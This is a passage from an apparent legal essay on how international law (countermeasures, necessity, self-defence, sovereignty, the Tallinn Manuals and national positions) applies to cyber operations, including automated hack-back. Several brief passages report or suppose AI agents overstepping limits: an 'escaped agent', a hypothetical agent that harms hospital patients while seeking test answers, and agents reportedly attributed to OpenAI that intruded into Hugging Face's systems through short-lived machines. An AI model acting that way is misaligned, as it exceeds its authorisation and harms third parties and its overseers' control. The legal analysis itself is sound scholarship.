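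The conditions for necessity are strict because State B may be innocent. The victim's response may not seriously impair an essential interest of State B, and the victim cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because the environmental dangers were not sufficiently certain or imminent.

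None of the targets in 2026 would have met this test. A government could do without a portal for Medicare statistics for a few weeks. Even for a power grid, the plea will often fail because striking back is not the only way to protect it, since the defender can disconnect the affected machines or block the traffic. Striking back is necessary only if those steps fail or would themselves cause the disaster, for instance because the grid cannot run without the connection.

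### Self-defence

Rule 71 permits a state to defend itself by force against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack. The defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the UN Security Council.

The right of self-defence could in theory extend to attacks by an escaped agent. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a private group could carry out an armed attack without a state's involvement, and that the attacker's intention did not matter if the scale and effects were grave enough. On that view, an agent that killed many patients while looking for test answers might trigger the right. Other experts disagreed on both points, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another.

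Even on the majority's view, the victim could hardly bomb the company's data centre or wreck it by cyber means if the company was willing to switch the agent off, because force is necessary only when milder means will not work. Asking a cooperative company to act may be enough, but the victim may not know which company to contact. Hugging Face published its disclosure five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

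### A defence that strikes back within seconds

Engineers have pursued automated counter-attack for at least a decade. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* describes Mayhem, a prototype that won a competition held by a US defence research agency in 2016. Its designers wanted it to stop intrusions, identify their source and harm the originating system by exploiting flaws in the adversary's network.

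Stroppa concludes that such systems can hardly comply with the conditions for countermeasures, necessity or self-defence. They cannot tell whether an intrusion is a wrongful act or whether a state is responsible for it, and they cannot adjust their response to what is necessary and proportionate. She wrote when full autonomy in cyberspace still looked distant, and AI agents have since become far more capable. Better software can meet some of these conditions, but others depend on information it does not have.

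| Condition | Measure it applies to | Can software check it within seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion is under way | All three | Usually |
| A state has breached an obligation to the victim | Countermeasures | No, except perhaps where officials have already identified the state and the continuing breach |
| The other state has had notice, or the case is urgent | Countermeasures | Partly: software can send a notice, but only to a state it has identified |
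| The victim can reverse the response | Countermeasures | Mostly, if engineers limit the software to reversible steps |
| An essential interest is in grave and imminent peril | Necessity | Partly, if officials have listed the vital systems in advance |
| The operation is an armed attack | Self-defence | Rarely, because deaths and damage may appear only later |
| Milder steps would not work | Necessity, self-defence | Partly: software can try blocking and disconnection first |
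| The response is not excessive | Countermeasures, self-defence | No, because it depends on who else uses the target |
| The response spares the other state's essential interests | Necessity | No, for the same reason |

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how little a defender may know. Suppose the servers had belonged to a government whose software automatically disabled every machine that took part in an attack. The agents worked through many short-lived virtual computers and ran their controls through public services. The software might have disabled the application on Modal, whose owner was another victim, or a service that thousands of people were using. It would not have reached the agents unless it traced them to OpenAI's network.

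More capable software would not necessarily have solved this. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. The analysis still took hours rather than seconds, and the company still did not know whose agents they were. The missing evidence was in OpenAI's internal records, so even the most skilled analysis of the victim's logs could not have produced it.

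Automated counter-attack is easier to justify when officials have made most of the legal decisions beforehand. During a long campaign, a government might attribute certain servers to State B, warn State B, and then authorise software to disable those servers for an hour whenever they attacked again. The software would then only have to recognise a known machine and a continuing breach. Officials would have to keep checking the list of servers, because the attacker could give one up and an innocent customer could rent it.

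### Who bears the risk when it hits the wrong state

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. For most of the Tallinn experts, that includes the risk that its software mistakes another state for the attacker and disables servers there. Rule 25 of the Tallinn Manual also prohibits countermeasures that violate obligations owed to a third state. If State B attacks through a server in State C, the victim therefore may not breach its obligations to State C when it takes countermeasures against State B.

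Necessity can justify action against an innocent state's server, but the victim may still have to pay for the damage, because the Articles leave open the question of compensation even when the plea succeeds. Compensation seems fair, since the innocent state suffered a loss for the victim's benefit. A mistaken claim of self-defence is the most dangerous of the three, because the response may itself be an unlawful use of force. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake would excuse it. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for the attacks it was answering, which suggests that the state using force bears the risk of weak evidence.

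If State C also has an automated defence, its software may treat the mistaken strike as an attack and respond before an official in either country has read an alert. Haataja warns that conflict may escalate if automatic hack-backs are based on wrong assessments, and notes that these assessments depend on both technical and non-technical information.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes treaty wording that would make a state responsible for harm caused by an autonomous system it deployed, if the system acted within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person had chosen the target. The state would escape responsibility only if it showed both that people had enough control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

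They measure control with a weighted score from 0 to 1. How well the state can override the system counts for 30 percent, and its ability to understand and to predict the system for 25 percent each. The time available to intervene and the quality of the records count for 10 percent each. The required score rises with the probability *p* that the target is civilian:

required score = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*)

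Here *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. They set *R* at 15, which makes the required score for a purely civilian target 0.98. Their hypothetical well-governed defensive system scores only 0.91, so a state that used it against a commercial server could not rely on the exception. They acknowledge that the weights and the value of *R* are illustrative. No court has adopted them. The threshold also comes from the law of armed conflict, which does not govern a peacetime hack-back.

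The exception could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Under existing law, if a state's own agency runs an AI agent, the agent's conduct is generally attributed to the state, even if the agent exceeds its orders. The proposed wording would excuse some harm because the agent went outside its limits, which is when the victim is least able to predict or prevent that harm.

Stroppa suggests that states may cautiously let autonomous tools carry out a more modest response called retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that requires no earlier breach. For example, a government's software could cut off all traffic from a foreign cloud provider as soon as an attack arrived from there. This would inconvenience the provider's other customers, and the government would have to check that no treaty guaranteed them access. But if the software blocked the wrong provider, the government could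 restore the connection and would normally owe other states nothing.

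## What governments have taken up from the manuals

Some of the conditions that a victim state must meet before it strikes back are in texts that no government signed. A government can take up an expert's rule in five ways. Its lawyers may cite the manual, adopt the rule in a national position or write it into military doctrine. Its ministers may invoke the rule against a wrongdoer, and its armed forces and spy agencies may change what they do. A foreign ministry can cite the Tallinn Manual while a spy agency in the same country ignores it. There is less evidence for the later items on this list, because governments publish legal papers but keep operations secret.

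### Who has published a national position

In September 2025 Agnes Kasper, head of the law branch at the CCDCOE, told a Council of Europe committee that 35 states and two international organisations had published positions. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) lists the states by name and adds Belgium and Slovenia, making 37 states. Latvia's cabinet approved a position on 1 December 2026 (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Cabinet of Ministers approves Latvia’s position*, 2026), which brings the total to 38.

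Europe accounts for 20 of these, counting Russia. Asia has nine, including China, Iran, Israel, Japan and Pakistan. Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Cuba are the only ones from Latin America and the Caribbean. The other five are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Kenya, the only African country on the list. No Arab government or Pacific island state is on it, and India, Indonesia, Turkey and Ukraine are also missing. Botswana, Fiji, Malawi, Mauritius, Senegal, Spain and Vanuatu have told the UN that they are working on positions.

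The African Union adopted a common position in January 2024 for its 55 members, and the European Union adopted one that November for its 27. Including the states that have published their own, 103 states have some position. But a common position is weaker evidence of a member's views than that member's own paper, because it contains only what all the members could accept.

Lawyers also disagree about how much legal weight these documents carry. Kasper's team asked officials from 46 states, and nearly all thought that positions had some weight, at least where the wording was precise. Many accepted that a position could interpret a treaty or express *opinio juris*. They were divided on whether it could also count as state practice, because the same document would then supply both elements of a customary rule. A more recent study, reported in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal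 weight of cyber positions*, calls on governments to reduce this uncertainty.

### Citing a rule and adopting it

Slovenia cites Tallinn 2.0 in 13 of the 44 footnotes to its 2026 position, which clearly counts as uptake of the first kind. It treats the manual's rules less consistently. On due diligence, it agrees with the manual almost completely, including that there is no general duty of prevention. It sides with the majority of the Tallinn experts in holding that data is not an "object", although it considers manipulating data unlawful when this endangers medical services.

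On sovereignty, Slovenia cites the commentary to Rule 4 but departs from it in two ways that matter for AI agents. It counts a temporary loss of function as a violation, although the experts could not agree on whether it is one. It also refers to harm caused "with the intention to cause such harm", whereas the experts agreed that intent was unnecessary. In the hospital example, the harm would be serious enough under Slovenia's wording, but State A could reply that it never intended the harm. Slovenia may not have meant to create this defence, because the drafting is loose and the example that follows does not mention intent.

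Governments also adopt rules without citing them. Slovenia defines a cyberattack as an operation, "whether offensive or defensive, that is reasonably expected to cause injury or death", or damage or destruction. This is the wording of Rule 92, but Slovenia does not footnote it, so a count of citations would miss it.

Governments may also cite a manual to disagree with it. In 2019 the Dutch government told its parliament that it generally endorsed Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual. The same year, the French defence ministry cited the Tallinn experts' definition of an attack but rejected it, because France did not accept that an attack had to cause physical harm. Both governments treated the manual as the text they had to respond to, which is a kind of influence even when a government disagrees.

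### Britain and the rule on sovereignty

Britain is the best-known dissenter. In 2018 Attorney General Jeremy Wright said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty created a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, a state that disables a foreign server breaks international law only if it coerces the other state, uses force or breaches some other obligation. The state whose agent disabled the hospital's bookings would therefore probably have acted lawfully.

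The British view has some logic, since states have long spied on one another without treating each intrusion as a breach, and few treaties or judgments deal with remote interference that causes no damage. The view also suits a country with capable hackers. The main difficulty is the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which treated Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters as a violation of sovereignty. A British lawyer can reply that sending warships is different from sending data, but that difference could limit the rule without showing that no rule exists.

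Britain has since tried to rely more on the ban on intervention. In 2022 Suella Braverman, a later attorney general, gave examples of operations that could breach it, including coercive disruption of essential medical services and energy supplies. This narrows the practical gap, but a victim would still have to prove coercion, and damage that an agent causes by accident is not coercive.

Most governments that have taken a view disagree with Britain and treat sovereignty as a rule whose violation is unlawful in itself. Brazil, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland and Vietnam were among those that said so during the UN negotiations. These governments disagree about how far the rule reaches. The African Union takes the strictest position, that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, even if it causes no harm.

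The African position also conflicts with the majority view in the commentary to Rule 32 that remote copying does not violate international law. In the African Union's view, an AI agent violates sovereignty when it enters a foreign network, before it copies anything. Tallinn 3.0 will have to either revise the commentary or explain why the opinion of most of nineteen experts should outweigh a text adopted for 55 states.

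New Zealand is closer to the other end. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, its updated 2025 position repeats that not every intrusion violates sovereignty and adds that the rule does not prevent a state from taking "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" to defend itself against malicious actors. This could greatly help a state that lets an agent hack back. If sovereignty does not forbid the response, the state need not justify it as a countermeasure, and so need not prove that another state was behind the intrusion. It would still have to show that the response was necessary and did very little damage, which would be difficult if the agent had disabled a hospital's bookings.

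### Due diligence and collective countermeasures

ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO allies with a position on due diligence regard it as a binding duty, while Britain and the United States hold that it is not yet binding in cyberspace. At the UN, Thailand and Egypt added that the duty should depend on what each state can do. That qualification protects poorer states, which may be unable to find an AI agent running on a rented server. Under it, the United States would have to do the most, since it has the means to supervise the leading AI companies, but it does not accept the duty.

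States have taken official positions on collective countermeasures more recently. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, challenged the limit in Rule 24 of Tallinn 2.0, telling the CCDCOE's conference that states not directly injured should be able to take countermeasures in support of one that was. Delerue, a scholar of cyber law, notes that few publications had dealt with these questions before. France rejected the idea within months. New Zealand was open to it in limited circumstances, and Canada found too little state practice to support it.

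Estonia's argument is about fairness. A small state may be unable to answer a powerful attacker alone, so a right that only the victim can exercise is worth little to it. The objection is that every additional participant can misjudge who is responsible, and that risk grows if an ally hands the task to an automated system that has no access to the original evidence. France and Estonia both belong to the European Union, so the EU's common position could not adopt either view without contradicting a member state.

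| | Is sovereignty a rule? | Is due diligence binding? | May states other than the victim take countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Not yet | Left open |
| France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estonia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slovenia | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |

France and Estonia each accept some of the manual's positions but not others. France agrees with the manual on all three points in the table but rejects its definition of an attack. Estonia, which hosts the centre behind the manuals, disagrees on the third point.

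### Military doctrine

Military doctrine should be better evidence than a diplomatic paper, since officers use it to plan operations. The most important example is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (AJP-3.20). The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) treats it as a statement of the allies' legal views and, like the national positions, as a clarification that only states can give.

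The current edition dates from 2020, before most of the allies had published a position. A review is under way, and Kasper and her co-author Karine Veersalu want it to build on the points the allies now agree on. They count 17 allies with their own positions and ten more covered by the European Union's text. The other five had published nothing: Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey.

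How much of military doctrine came from the manuals is hard to tell from its wording. The first Tallinn experts drew on national military manuals, so where doctrine and the Tallinn Manual agree, either may have influenced the other, or both may repeat an older treaty. Disagreements are easier to interpret. A 2023 US Army publication uses "attack" for manipulating an enemy's data, which shows that the Army has not adopted even the manual's basic vocabulary, though its lawyers know the manual well.

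### How states react to real operations

*A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), an article by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany in the *American Journal of International Law*, is the best-known attempt to compare the manuals with events. Efrony and Shany chose eleven cyber operations that took place after the first manual came out in 2013, including the intrusions at Sony Pictures in 2014 and the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and the WannaCry and NotPetya malware of 2017. For each case they examined how the victim and other governments publicly described the operation, whom they blamed and what they did.

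Governments rarely invoked the rules. Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept them, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Many preferred silence or ambiguity, which left them free to run similar operations themselves. The study found one reason for optimism, which was that states might look more favourably on common rules as they came to need coordinated responses to attacks.

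The Sony case shows why a government may have little use for international law even when it is angry about an intrusion. President Obama called the intrusion "cyber vandalism", promised a proportionate response and imposed sanctions on North Korea. Such sanctions are normally retorsion, so the United States did not have to show that North Korea had broken any rule. States also don't have to show this to expel diplomats or charge hackers under national law. Only a state that wants to take countermeasures or use force in self-defence needs to establish a breach, and few victims have openly claimed to do either.

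The study covers only eleven cases, and outsiders can study only those that governments or companies chose to publicise. A government may also make a legal complaint in private. Still, other work from the period suggests the same pattern. *Tracing Opinio Juris in National Cyber Security Strategy Documents*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, summarises Ann Väljataga's study of national cyber strategies. It describes strong national positions as more often "expressed or communicated than practiced".

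Later events change this picture only slightly. In 2020 Georgia accused Russian military intelligence of an operation that had taken down thousands of websites, and complained that Russia had infringed its sovereignty. That is closer to a legal claim than most of what Efrony and Shany found. In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for an attack on its government's systems and cut diplomatic relations, which is again retorsion. Albania did so without a published legal position, and still has none.

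A proper update of the study would need a reliable record of what governments claim after each incident. *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, proposes that UN members report every year on their positions and on each time they invoked international law in response to a cyber operation. If states agreed, researchers could compare what governments write in general papers with what they say when they are the victim.

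### Whether 2025's silence lasted into 2026

Jeff Biller's review of 2025 in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) suggests that states have taken more positions but settled little. He describes a pattern of states affirming that the law of armed conflict applied to cyber operations without explaining how. They did not agree on whether loss of function or corrupted data makes an operation an attack, and they said little about distinction or proportionality. Biller thinks the silence is deliberate, because a clear rule would limit operations that states find useful.

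His claim about armed conflict fits the positions that CADE describes from 2025. Thailand affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to cyberwarfare, and South Korea emphasised restraint and the protection of civilians. New Zealand's statement on defensive measures was much more specific, but it concerned peacetime sovereignty.

Slovenia's 2026 paper is a partial exception because it answers several questions that Biller listed as open. Slovenia holds that loss of function can make an operation an attack, that data is not an object, and that civilians who hack to weaken the enemy's military may lose their protection. But loss of function counts only if it is "sufficiently devastating in its effects", and Slovenia does not define that threshold. Slovenia also says it will assess sovereignty, coercion and force case by case. The paper could therefore help a commander identify the right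 question, but often would not provide the answer.

China submitted the other prominent paper of 2026 to the UN in July. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents the paper's main new idea as a principle of "digital sovereignty", added to China's earlier principle of cyber sovereignty. The accounts of the paper from the ministry and the state news agency contain nothing that helps a lawyer decide whether a particular operation is an attack. Biller's description therefore still fits the powers that run the most operations, although a smaller state with less to lose has been more forthcoming.

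### What the positions say about AI

According to Xinhua's *中, '디지털인텔리전스 시대 글로벌 사이버 거버넌스에 관한 중국의 입장 문건' 발표* (2026), China's paper says every state has the right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, without pressure to take sides. It also calls for an effective response to the risks AI creates for cybersecurity and for new international rules that keep up with the times. These demands concern trade, technology and future law, not what existing law requires of a government when its agent breaks into a foreign network.

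Slovenia's paper does not mention AI or autonomy, even though it was published after the first AI-run espionage campaign. Slovenia promises only to revise the text as science and technology develop. It may not need to address AI agents when deciding whether an operation counts as force, because it judges that by the operation's scale and effects, regardless of the means. But some of its other tests depend on what people intend. Coercion requires an intention to change another state's behaviour, and a violation of sovereignty perhaps requires an intention to cause harm. The paper does not consider how these tests apply to an agent that chooses its own steps.

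Officials elsewhere also seem to have overlooked the subject. When Kasper's team asked which topics existing positions neglected, participants named nine, including neutrality, evidence, compensation and data as an object, but not AI. The meetings took place in 2024, before agents could run intrusions largely on their own, so the answers might be different today.

Slovenia's paper does, however, accept that a series of operations, each too minor to be an armed attack, can amount to one if their combined consequences are grave enough. A lawyer could use the same reasoning when an agent causes slight harm at a thousand companies. But Slovenia applies it only to armed attack, not to sovereignty, where most such cases would fall.

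### The handbook, the Toolkit and training

A manual can also reach governments through the people who help them write their positions. Kubo Mačák, Talita Dias and Kasper wrote the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025) for a project run by the University of Exeter, the CCDCOE and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan. They consulted 77 officials at closed meetings in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington, according to the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions*. The book has 176 pages and a two-page checklist for officials who are short of time.

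The handbook covers the whole process, from deciding why a government wants a position to choosing its format. It also lists legal choices that other states have faced, such as whether sovereignty is a rule and whether coercion depends on intent or effect. An official who starts with these questions is working with the Tallinn Manual's categories, even if the official's answers differ from the manual's. Kasper's presentation listed academic writing on cyber law among the sources drafters could use, alongside national positions and UN documents.

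The Cyber Law Toolkit does something similar for lawyers assessing a particular incident. It is a free website that covers 35 invented scenarios, each with a legal analysis, and nearly 80 real incidents. It also quotes national positions side by side, so a lawyer can see which governments support a given view. The University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* (2025) reports that several official positions have acknowledged it. Its partners include the CCDCOE, the ICRC, the US Naval War College and Wuhan University in China, a wider base than the manuals had.

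Governments also pick up these habits through training. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for developing the alliance's forces, says that the CCDCOE supports allies on legal questions through research, training and exercises. The European Union helps other countries learn how to draft a position. In 2023 the UN's disarmament institute held a scenario-based workshop with support from China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Western governments mostly valued such exercises as a way to reach a common understanding of existing rules, while Iran and Russia thought that scenarios could support the case for a new treaty.

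This process risks becoming circular. The CCDCOE sponsors the Tallinn Manuals and co-produces both the handbook and the Toolkit, and the experts writing the third manual will treat national positions as evidence of *opinio juris*. A government could copy a rule from the second manual into its position with little thought, and the experts could then record it in the third as something that states believe. The borrowed wording in Slovenia's paper shows how this might happen. But a rule that a government knowingly adopts still represents its own view, even if it came from a manual, and the African Union, Britain and New Zealand have all disagreed with the manual.

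### Influence on vocabulary and on conduct

The manuals have influenced how governments talk about cyber operations. Before 2013 a legal adviser had no standard way to divide these operations into violations of sovereignty, interventions, uses of force and attacks. Most detailed government positions now follow roughly that order, and Rule 92's phrasing has spread well beyond Slovenia. Kasper and Veersalu use nearly the same words to describe what NATO's members have in common. A shared vocabulary is useful because two governments can hardly settle a dispute if they mean different things by "attack".

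A government can also use a manual's vocabulary without making a legal claim. When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty. Three months later, Attorney General Jeremy Wright denied that sovereignty contained a separate rule for cyber operations. The two statements are consistent if Britain used the word politically, but a reader who counted the first as an invocation of Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 would have been mistaken.

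To show that the manuals influence conduct, a researcher would need cases in which a state could have carried out an operation but held back because of a rule. Governments seldom reveal such decisions. Biller observes that in recent conflicts states have mostly avoided physical destruction in their cyber operations, preferring to gain access to networks in advance or disrupt services. If they do this to stay below the threshold of an attack, the rule has changed their conduct, though perhaps in a way that harms civilians who depend on those services. But they may have other motives, such as keeping access secret or avoiding retaliation, and would then behave the same way without the manuals.

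AI agents could make it easier to trace the effect of a Tallinn rule, at least inside a government. An officer's respect for the law leaves few records, but engineers have to write down which machines an agent may damage and when it must stop. If those limits follow a Tallinn rule, the rule governs the agent's actions far more directly than a position paper could. Governments will probably keep such limits secret, and practice that other states cannot see does little to form customary law.

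## Who writes the manuals and whether they have the standing to do it

If engineers build a Tallinn rule into an AI agent's limits, the experts who wrote that rule influence military operations, although no voter or government gave them that power. Their standing has to come from the quality of their work and from how well they represent the states the rules concern. Critics doubt both, objecting to who the experts are, how they reach their conclusions and who hosts their meetings. Some also think manuals let governments avoid committing themselves.

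### The experts' countries and professions

Law professors, serving and retired military lawyers, and a few computer specialists wrote the first Tallinn Manual. About a third of them were American, and most of the others came from Australia, Canada and western Europe. According to Schmitt, the observers came from the ICRC, NATO's Allied Command Transformation and US Cyber Command, which conducts American military cyber operations.

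*The Tallinn Manual as an international event* (2013), a review from the Estonian defence think-tank ICDS, is favourable to the project but calls the legal experts' backgrounds "distinctly American and Old European" and finds no experts from the former Warsaw Pact countries. Their absence is surprising, because six of the eleven states then sponsoring the Tallinn centre had belonged to the Soviet bloc.

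Who the experts are matters because customary law is supposed to reflect the practice of states generally, and lawyers tend to know their own country's practice best. Schmitt defends the experts' reliance on four Western military manuals by arguing that lawyers find them especially useful and that all four are public.

The United States never joined Additional Protocol I, so when a rule from the Protocol appeared in the US *Commander's Handbook*, the experts took this as an indication that the rule was customary. This reasoning has some merit, since a state that follows a rule from a treaty it has not joined may believe that custom requires it. But India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey had not joined either, and Schmitt describes no similar use of their practice.

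The reviewer also notes that Schmitt was astonished at how closely the manual matched a 2012 speech by Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and questions whether the match was so surprising. Koh and many of the experts had probably learned the law from the same materials. The experts did not copy the speech, because they had approved their text two months before he gave it.

The second edition involved a wider group of experts and consultations with states, partly in response to such criticism. A description of the group as "diverse, experienced and global", quoted in Defense Daily, was only partly true. Americans were still the largest nationality, and none of the nineteen experts worked at an institution in Russia, Africa or Latin America.

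The leadership of the manuals changed less than the membership. Schmitt, who worked on the Tallinn and Lieber manuals, also spent three years as editor-in-chief of the Woomera Manual on military operations in space, according to his CV at the University of Texas School of Law. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor who served in the Tallinn groups, had helped produce the San Remo Manual. He has been a senior fellow of the Tallinn centre since May 2013, according to the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War's *CV Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg* (2018). The University of Adelaide's *Our people* lists Schmitt, several American officers and one lawyer from Xiamen University in China among the Woomera experts.

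This overlap has an innocent explanation, since few lawyers both know military operations well and have time to write a manual. But it means that a government lawyer should not count agreement among several manuals as several independent opinions.

The Lieber Manual's partners are also mostly Western. The Lieber Institute has recently added the US Air Force Academy and a centre at New York University, and its news list names no partners from China, Russia, Africa or Latin America. Singapore is the main exception. A workshop there in April 2026 brought in Southeast Asian academics, officials and company staff, and NUS CIL reports talks on subjects such as India's use of AI-enabled drone swarms. The workshop exposes the drafters to a wider range of arguments, but speaking at it does not in itself give participants a vote on the rules.

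Which countries the experts come from arguably matters more for AI than it did for cyber operations in 2013. Only a few countries build the most capable agents, but any country can be harmed by one, and a group drawn mainly from the countries that build them may give too little thought to the rest.

### Russian and Chinese criticism

Russian officials objected to the first manual within weeks of its publication. Chernenko, a journalist at the magazine *Kommersant-Vlast*, reported that the defence ministry's spokesman and the diplomat Andrei Krutskikh saw it as a step towards legitimising cyberwar. Krutskikh complained that the United States and its allies were agreeing on rules for fighting such wars while Russia was trying to prevent them through a code of conduct. According to the version of the article published by Worldcrunch, Russia wanted cyberwar banned, not just controlled.

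The usual reply is that regulating war does not mean approving of it. The Geneva Conventions, for example, protect prisoners without encouraging anyone to take them. Oleg Demidov of the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, partly accepted this, telling Chernenko that the manual seemed to explain what to do "if thunder strikes". But he thought that without a treaty to restrain states from starting cyberwars, the manual might make such wars seem a normal part of foreign policy. There is little evidence that this has happened. Stuxnet came before the manual, and governments have rarely cited the manual's rules to justify an operation.

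Russia's later objections concern how lawyers apply old law to new technology. Commenting on a UN draft, the Russian Federation (2020) called attempts to impose the law of armed conflict automatically in peacetime "potentially dangerous" and illogical. The Tallinn experts applied that law only to armed conflicts, so this objection does not count against them. The text in CCDCOE's *National position of the Russian Federation (2021)* (2021) makes a better point. It accepts that states' international obligations apply online, but not by "simple extrapolation", because people can act anonymously there. Much of what the experts did can fairly be called extrapolation. But anonymity is mainly a reason to require good evidence before blaming a state, and does not show that disabling a foreign hospital's computers is lawful.

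Russian scholars tend to present the manual as NATO's. Kozyulin (2026), in *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, attributes the second edition to "a group of NATO experts", and Garkusha-Bozhko, in *Problems of Typology of Armed Conflicts in Cyberspace*, writes of "experts from the NATO States". These descriptions are wrong for the 2017 group, but they show that the sponsor's name affects how outsiders read the rules.

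Although Kozyulin works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, he reaches conclusions that some Western critics share. He would extend the law of armed conflict to operations that disable systems without destroying them, and he wants lawyers to clarify whether the law protects data. A Russian member with these views would have strengthened the minority in the Tallinn group without preventing agreement.

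The most detailed Chinese criticism came from Huang Zhixiong, a law professor at Wuhan University, who spoke in a personal capacity at the CCDCOE's 2015 conference. According to Deeks (2015), in *Tallinn 2.0 and a Chinese View on the Tallinn Process*, Huang regretted the absence of non-Western states from the first manual and thought the manual helped to militarise cyber security. On the law, he wanted a higher threshold for a use of force and denied that a state could defend itself by force against non-state attackers or against an attack that was only imminent.

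Deeks observes that these views suit a country that wants to run vigorous cyber operations without triggering a military conflict. This may be true, but a broad right of self-defence likewise suits countries with strong armed forces. The interests of Huang's country do not make his reading of the law wrong.

Huang was also a member of the group that wrote Tallinn 2.0, which may only partly answer his complaint about representation. In the introduction to that edition, Schmitt attributes the rules on force to the first group of experts. If so, Huang had no vote on the rules he had criticised most. Schmitt and Pakkam later stated, however, that the second group adopted those rules too. If that is right, Huang accepted their wording, though not necessarily every view in the commentary.

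His distrust was common in China. Ku's *How China's Views on the Law of Jus ad Bellum* examines Chinese views on the use of force at a time when Beijing was resisting American pressure to publish a position on cyberwarfare. In a summary for Lawfare, Ku describes much of the Chinese commentary as "deeply suspicious" of the motives behind efforts such as the Tallinn Manual. *Reshaping the international legal order* (2026), a report from the Dutch research centre HCSS, argues that Beijing also pursues its own interests by gradually reinterpreting existing law. Chinese critics suspect the Tallinn experts of doing much the same. More Chinese and Russian members would therefore not make an expert group neutral, but each side would have to answer the other's arguments before agreeing on a rule.

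Opposition to applying existing law has so far been milder for military AI than for cyber operations. Lumiste (2023), in *There and Back Again*, calls the dispute between Russia and Western states over the law of armed conflict in cyberspace "still omnipresent" at the UN. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, finds no significant opposition to applying existing law to military AI. This helps the Lieber drafters with the easiest question, whether existing law applies, but states that agree on that can still disagree about what the law requires of someone who launches an agent.

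### Choices presented as existing law

A more representative group could still overstate what the law contains. Oliver Kessler and Wouter Werner's *Expertise, Uncertainty, and International Law* (2013) uses the first manual as a case study of a problem with relying on experts. Governments most want experts when the law is uncertain, which is also when the experts have the least settled law to report. If the experts choose one of several possible readings and call it *lex lata* (existing law), readers may not realize that the experts made a choice.

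Lianne Boer's *Restating the Law "As It Is"* (2013) examines how the Tallinn experts argued for their reading of the ban on force. This rule is a good test case because the experts' choices are visible. They extended the "scale and effects" test from armed attacks to lesser uses of force, which was a reasonable analogy but not one the International Court of Justice had drawn. They took the factors for borderline cases from Schmitt's own 1999 proposal, not from a court. Huang found the factors too malleable and thought the manual suggested a consensus that did not exist. His criticism is fair for operations that cause no physical damage, because two lawyers can apply every factor honestly and reach opposite results. It is less convincing for an operation that kills people, which almost any lawyer would call force.

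Other features of the method make such choices hard to check. Schmitt explains that the first group regularly relied on academic writing but seldom cited it, because its members considered such citations generally inappropriate in a manual. Readers may therefore not be able to tell whether an argument came from a court, a government or a professor's article. Schmitt also writes that what states do in cyberspace is "mostly classified". Experts who have worked in government may know more about it than they can publish, but readers cannot check that knowledge, and other states cannot respond to practice they have never seen.

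Defenders reply that the commentary records disagreement, including some views that no expert held. This makes the Tallinn Manuals more honest than a single-author textbook. But the experts decided which views were reasonable enough to include, and they could record only the views they knew about. The African Union's view that any unauthorised access is unlawful, for example, came later.

In 2015 Schmitt asked William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services for Britain's Royal Air Force, to review what critics had written about the first manual. Deeks reports that Boothby found only a few changes worth considering, including the important question of whether "attack" should cover major disruption that does no physical harm. Boothby had helped write the manual, so this was not an independent review. Schmitt had also asked him about changes to the commentary, not to the black-letter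 rules.

States can reject a rule, as Britain and France have done. But a government needs time and specialist lawyers to write a rejection, and if it stays silent, a contested rule can look accepted.

This objection is stronger for AI. By 2016 the Tallinn experts at least had some known state operations to consider, such as Stuxnet. No government has publicly admitted to running an autonomous cyber operation and explained why it was lawful, so a rule written specifically for AI agents would have almost no state practice behind it. The Lieber drafters can still apply general rules to agents, but they should clearly distinguish existing rules from their own inferences.

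### Military sponsors and freedom to operate

The CCDCOE is a military organisation, and the Lieber Institute is part of an academy that trains US Army officers. Armed forces want to keep their options open, so critics suspect that manuals from such institutions favour military freedom to operate.

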